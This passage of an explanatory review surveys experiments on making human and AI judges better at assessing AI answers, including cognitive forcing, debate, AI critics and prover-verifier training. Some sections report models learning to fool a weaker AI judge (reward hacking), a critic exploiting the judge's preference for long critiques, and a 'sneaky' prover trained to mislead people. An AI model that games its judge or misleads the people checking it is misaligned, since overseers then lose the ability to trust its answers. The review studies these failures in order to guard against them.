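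The paper argues from psychology and philosophy, and doesn't measure how often scientists have these illusions. The first illusion, in which people believe they understand something better than they do, is plausible. People overrate how well they understand zips, and ChatGPT users may overrate their understanding even more. A machine-checked proof doesn't prevent this illusion, because someone can know for certain that a theorem is true, read a fluent summary of the proof, and wrongly feel that they see why it is true.

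The evidence on the second illusion is mixed. *IdeaTaste* found that AI proposals, taken together, can cite as wide a range of work as a human research community, which counts against the simplest version of the worry. But AI has done best where researchers can check the result with a proof checker or a benchmark. If researchers follow these successes, they may neglect questions whose answers are harder to check, including many about AI safety.

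The philosopher Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that scientists can safely take ideas from a model they don't understand, as long as they justify the ideas in some other way. If an AI suggests a link between two properties of knots, for example, mathematicians can try to prove it, and the proof doesn't depend on how the AI arrived at it. This is a good answer to the worry that scientists will believe false things, but Messeri and Crockett are also worried about true things that nobody understands.

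People who want to understand a result can do so after it has been verified. Within days of the 3-SAT result, researchers had posted simpler proofs. A computer had already confirmed that the theorem was true, so they were presumably trying to understand why it was true.

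## What makes human judgement of AI explanations more accurate?

No proof checker can verify the answers to most questions people ask an AI, so someone has to judge those answers. Researchers have tried to improve this judgement by changing what the judge does and sees, and what developers reward. In nearly all their experiments, people judge answers or explanations they were given.

An intervention improves judgement only if it reduces acceptance of wrong answers by a larger proportion than acceptance of right ones. Anything that makes people warier will lead them to reject more wrong answers, but this alone doesn't make their judgement more accurate. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a stern warning halves both figures. The reader now rejects 70% of wrong answers instead of 40%, but is still 1.33 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong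 one (the likelihood ratio), so acceptance is no better a sign that an answer is right.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such steps with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in each to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three quarters of the time and explained the replacements it suggested. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

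When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with forcing. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with forcing. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing removed only part of the harm done by a bad suggestion.

Across all the meals, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so these averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore led people to reject more good suggestions. They still seemed to get better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, since the likelihood ratio rose from about 1.1 to 1.4. If these rates stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI was wrong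 less than about a fifth of the time.

The three forcing designs did not differ reliably. People found them more complex than the ordinary designs, and the people who most liked or trusted a system tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. A company that let users vote on the design might therefore choose the one that protects them least from the AI's mistakes.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on their judgements, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

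*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that participants saw only after they had read the AI's finished draft and judged whether it was ready to use. The 214 participants reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and a third did both. The group that named assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than the group that considered a failed or changed step, but no group did significantly better than people who just clicked "Proceed".

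### Less trust in right and wrong advice alike

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three changes to AI advice. The 400 participants answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two photographed jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw ordinary advice. Others saw that advice with a reminder to verify it, with red highlighting on the words with the highest model uncertainty, or rewritten to argue for an answer without stating it.

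The researchers looked only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. On the logic questions, people changed to the AI's answer at these rates:

| | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

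Highlighting made people significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, and so did leaving the answer unstated. Both also seemed to make people less likely to follow right advice, and neither reliably improved the likelihood ratio. The pattern was clearer with the jars, where leaving out the final number reduced the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%, and towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. Leaving it out also made people take much longer.

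Only the reminder significantly improved the likelihood ratio, and only on the two logic questions (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence that a general warning would help, because Bo and colleagues made several such comparisons and a simple warning did not reduce false insights in the anagram experiments. People may also stop noticing a reminder that they see under every answer.

Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the advice, but the group with ordinary advice still changed to a wrong answer 56% of the time. Answering first can make people think about a question, but those who can't solve it may have little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's.

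### Putting an explanation into one's own words

Teachers often check whether students understand something by asking them to explain or apply it. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether such tasks also correct students' own sense of how well they understand. They used an explainer video about energy instead of an AI explanation. All the students, who were training to be primary school teachers, watched the video, and some then had 30 minutes to apply its four principles to new examples, such as a car driving uphill.

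The 88 students who did the task rated their understanding at 3.60 out of 5 after the video and 3.30 after the task. They scored no better on a knowledge test than 96 students who only watched the video, so the task seems to have made them less confident without teaching them more.

Lower confidence was probably more realistic, because both groups got only about half of the test questions right. The evidence that students became better at judging their own knowledge is weaker. Felt understanding correlated with test scores at 0.36 among those who did the task and 0.21 among those who only watched, but chance could explain the difference. The questionnaire also changed between the two ratings, because questions about the video no longer made sense after the task.

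In a second experiment, applying the principles lowered students' felt understanding more than restating them did. After either task, the correlation between felt understanding and knowledge was too weak to rule out chance. A month later, the correlation was 0.50 among students who had done a task and close to zero among those who hadn't, but only 48 students remained in the comparison.

The video was accurate, so the experiments don't show whether putting an explanation in one's own words helps people notice that it is false. The woman who learned about wings could have retold the chatbot's explanation perfectly without noticing that it was wrong. Applying it to a paper aeroplane would have been more useful, because the explanation implies that a paper aeroplane can't glide on its flat wings.

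### Correcting a misreading

People often draw conclusions that a chart doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about charts explaining an AI's credit decisions. They found that extra charts didn't reliably correct these mistakes, and that some people used the new charts to confirm what they already believed.

The researchers then built a chatbot that deals with the mistake before it answers the question. Suppose someone is looking at a curve that shows how an applicant's score would change with their rate of on-time payments. The curve is steep, so they ask whether this was the most important factor in the decision. The chatbot takes four steps:

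1. It works out that the person wants to know which factor mattered most.
2. It checks whether the curve can answer that question.
3. It explains that the curve shows what would happen if the payment rate changed, and doesn't measure how much the rate contributed to the current score.
4. It shows another chart that does measure each factor's contribution.

In an online experiment, 316 people studied either such curves or a chart of each factor's contribution. Some had only the chart and a short note, while others could also question a chatbot that either stopped after step 3 or took all four steps. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot, and could choose "cannot tell from this explanation".

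| Correctly recognised that the chart couldn't answer | Chart only | Steps 1–3 | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

For each kind of chart, people who used the full chatbot also did about 13 percentage points better on questions that could be answered from the chart. They would have done worse on those questions if they had only learned to say "cannot tell" more often, so they did get better at telling supported conclusions from unsupported ones.

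Using the chatbot took about six extra minutes, and some of the benefit may come from that extra time with the charts. The researchers had also prepared the chatbot to correct the kinds of misreading that they then tested, and they tested people immediately afterwards. The experiment didn't measure whether people noticed when the AI's decision was wrong, which someone who reads a chart correctly may still miss.

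### Letting two models argue

An explanation is more useful when checking it is easier than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only in that case. In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Each model is meant to do some of the checking by pointing out the other's mistakes.

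Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. As an invented example, suppose the question is why a captain turned his ship around. The right answer is a fuel leak, and the wrong one is a mutiny. The debate would go like this:

1. Two copies of a model receive the whole story, and each is told which answer to defend.
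2. Both write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. The model defending "mutiny" quotes a sailor shouting at the captain.
3. A program checks each quotation against the story and marks it as verified if the words match exactly.
4. Each model reads the other's argument and writes a reply. The model defending "fuel leak" quotes a later passage in which the sailor apologises, before the ship has turned.
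5. After three rounds, the judge reads everything and says how likely each answer is to be right.

Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after two AI models debated and 60% of the time with no help. When a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half of the time, they were right 78% of the time, even though they or another AI model could question it. Their most common mistake was failing to get a model that was defending the wrong answer to reveal the important quotations. In a debate, the opposing model has a reason to find those quotations.

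Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. This lowered an AI judge's accuracy when one model argued alone but raised it when two models debated, because the models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

The debates relied on the verified quotations because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a model could otherwise invent a story in which its answer was right. The researchers had also trained the 21 judges and selected them from a group of 30, so ordinary users might not do as well.

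Later experiments have used questions that people already have opinions about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while advice from a single model lowered it by 1.3.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after advice from a single model.

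The rise of 16 points overstates what debate achieved. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so people who had guessed again would have improved too. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people being right at the end, which is not clearly better than guessing or than the final score of the group with a single adviser. These debates had no program to verify quotations, which may be one reason the judges did so much worse than those in the earlier study.

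Confidence after a debate was a fairly informative signal of whether a judgement was right, and a much better one than the feeling that a one-sided AI argument had helped. In Khan and colleagues' study, 65% of judgements were made with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of their judges' most confident answers were right, compared with 61% of all answers. In both studies, high confidence was about twice as common among right judgements as among wrong ones.

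Combining several people's judgements also improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's separate judgements and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

### AI critics

A critic is a model that looks for faults in an answer without having to defend an alternative. In 2024, OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred a trained critic's comments on faulty code to human reviewers' comments 63% of the time. This preference is weak evidence by itself, since people might also prefer a confident account of a bug that isn't there. The critic did invent bugs, but people working with it invented fewer than it did alone and caught about as many real ones.

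Developers can use critics during training as well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. One round of training works like this:

1. The model writes a solution to a problem.
2. The same model, now acting as a critic, reads the solution and argues that it is wrong.
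3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write solutions and critiques like the ones that earned high rewards.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's ability to recognise correct answers stayed about the same for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. The gain from the critic is small, but the model also kept its accuracy as training continued. That matters for tasks with no answer key, where developers can't see when accuracy has started to fall.

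The critic could also fool the judge. In early experiments, the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic's grew until it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which could also cut short a correct but complicated objection.

All the judges in this experiment were AI models, and debate doesn't always help AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A larger gap in ability between the debaters and the judge may make debate less reliable in general. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate worked better than three other ways of supervising a stronger AI, but all four became less reliable as that AI grew stronger.

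### Training solutions to be checkable

Developers can train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems whose answers they knew. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then rewarded a larger model, the prover, for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when the prover played a "helpful" role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. The researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and repeated the process.

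As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, but that model's solutions were harder for people to check. Developers may therefore have to give up some accuracy to get explanations that people can judge. The method also needs known answers, so it can't directly teach a model to write checkable arguments about questions that nobody can settle.

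### Rating answers later

A rater who has just read some advice has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can influence that guess. Raters could avoid this problem by waiting to see the result. For example, a shopper who gives a chatbot five stars for saying that a camera is waterproof might lower the rating to one star after water damages the camera.

Waiting for real consequences would make training very slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them in their 2025 work on "hindsight simulation". A model gives advice, a simulated user acts on it, and the rater sees a plausible outcome, such as a product arriving without the promised feature, before scoring the advice. Models trained on these scores served users better than models trained on immediate scores in simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. People who tried the shopping assistants also did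 better with the one trained on hindsight scores.

This method depends on the outcome revealing the mistake. It suits advice about a camera better than an explanation of how wings work, because someone can believe a false explanation of wings all their life without anything going wrong. The simulated outcomes also have to be realistic. If the simulator makes the same factual errors as the model, the rater may see the bad advice succeed.

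Automatic checks, which need no rater, gave the highest accuracy in the mathematics experiment with the AI critic. But Kenton and colleagues list tasks that such checks can't cover, including summarising long documents, doing open-ended research and making decisions that involve competing values.

### The measures compared

The table includes measures from earlier sections. "Discrimination" means telling right answers or conclusions from wrong ones.

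| Measure | Effect on judgement | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Little effect on false insights; better discrimination on two logic questions | People may stop noticing it |
| Thinking before seeing the AI's answer | Probably better discrimination in one experiment; no benefit in another | People also reject some good advice |
| Questions about a finished AI draft | No clear effect | Extra work |
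| Highlighting uncertain words or leaving the answer unstated | Mainly lowers trust overall | Slower, and people lose good advice |
| Explaining or applying an explanation oneself | Lowers confidence; better discrimination unproven | Up to 30 minutes |
| Guided correction of misreadings | Better discrimination between supported and unsupported conclusions | Tested only on charts, immediately afterwards |
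| Arguments for and against an answer | Possibly better discrimination | Small groups, and chance could explain the result |
| Wording that matches the model's confidence | Better discrimination, but no more correct final answers | People often can't replace an answer they doubt |
| Links to sources | Better discrimination | Most people don't open them |
| Debate with verified quotations | Much better discrimination | Needs evidence that a program or person can verify |
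| Debate without verified quotations | Probably somewhat better discrimination | Final accuracy can stay close to guessing |
| AI critics | Help people find errors; keep an AI judge reliable for longer in training | Critics invent faults and can exploit the judge |
| Training for checkable solutions | Better discrimination in school mathematics | Lower accuracy, and a by-product that misleads people |
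| Ratings after simulated consequences | Training rewards misleading advice less | The outcome has to reveal the mistake |
| Automatic checks during training | Replace the rater's judgement of the answer | Don't cover open-ended tasks or the explanation |
| Predicting the AI's next output | Can reveal that a sense of understanding is false | Needs further cases to test |
| Comparison with randomised networks | Exposes findings that don't depend on what a network learned | Can't choose between explanations that fit equally well |
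| Machine-checked proof | Almost never accepts an invalid proof | People still have to judge what the theorem means |
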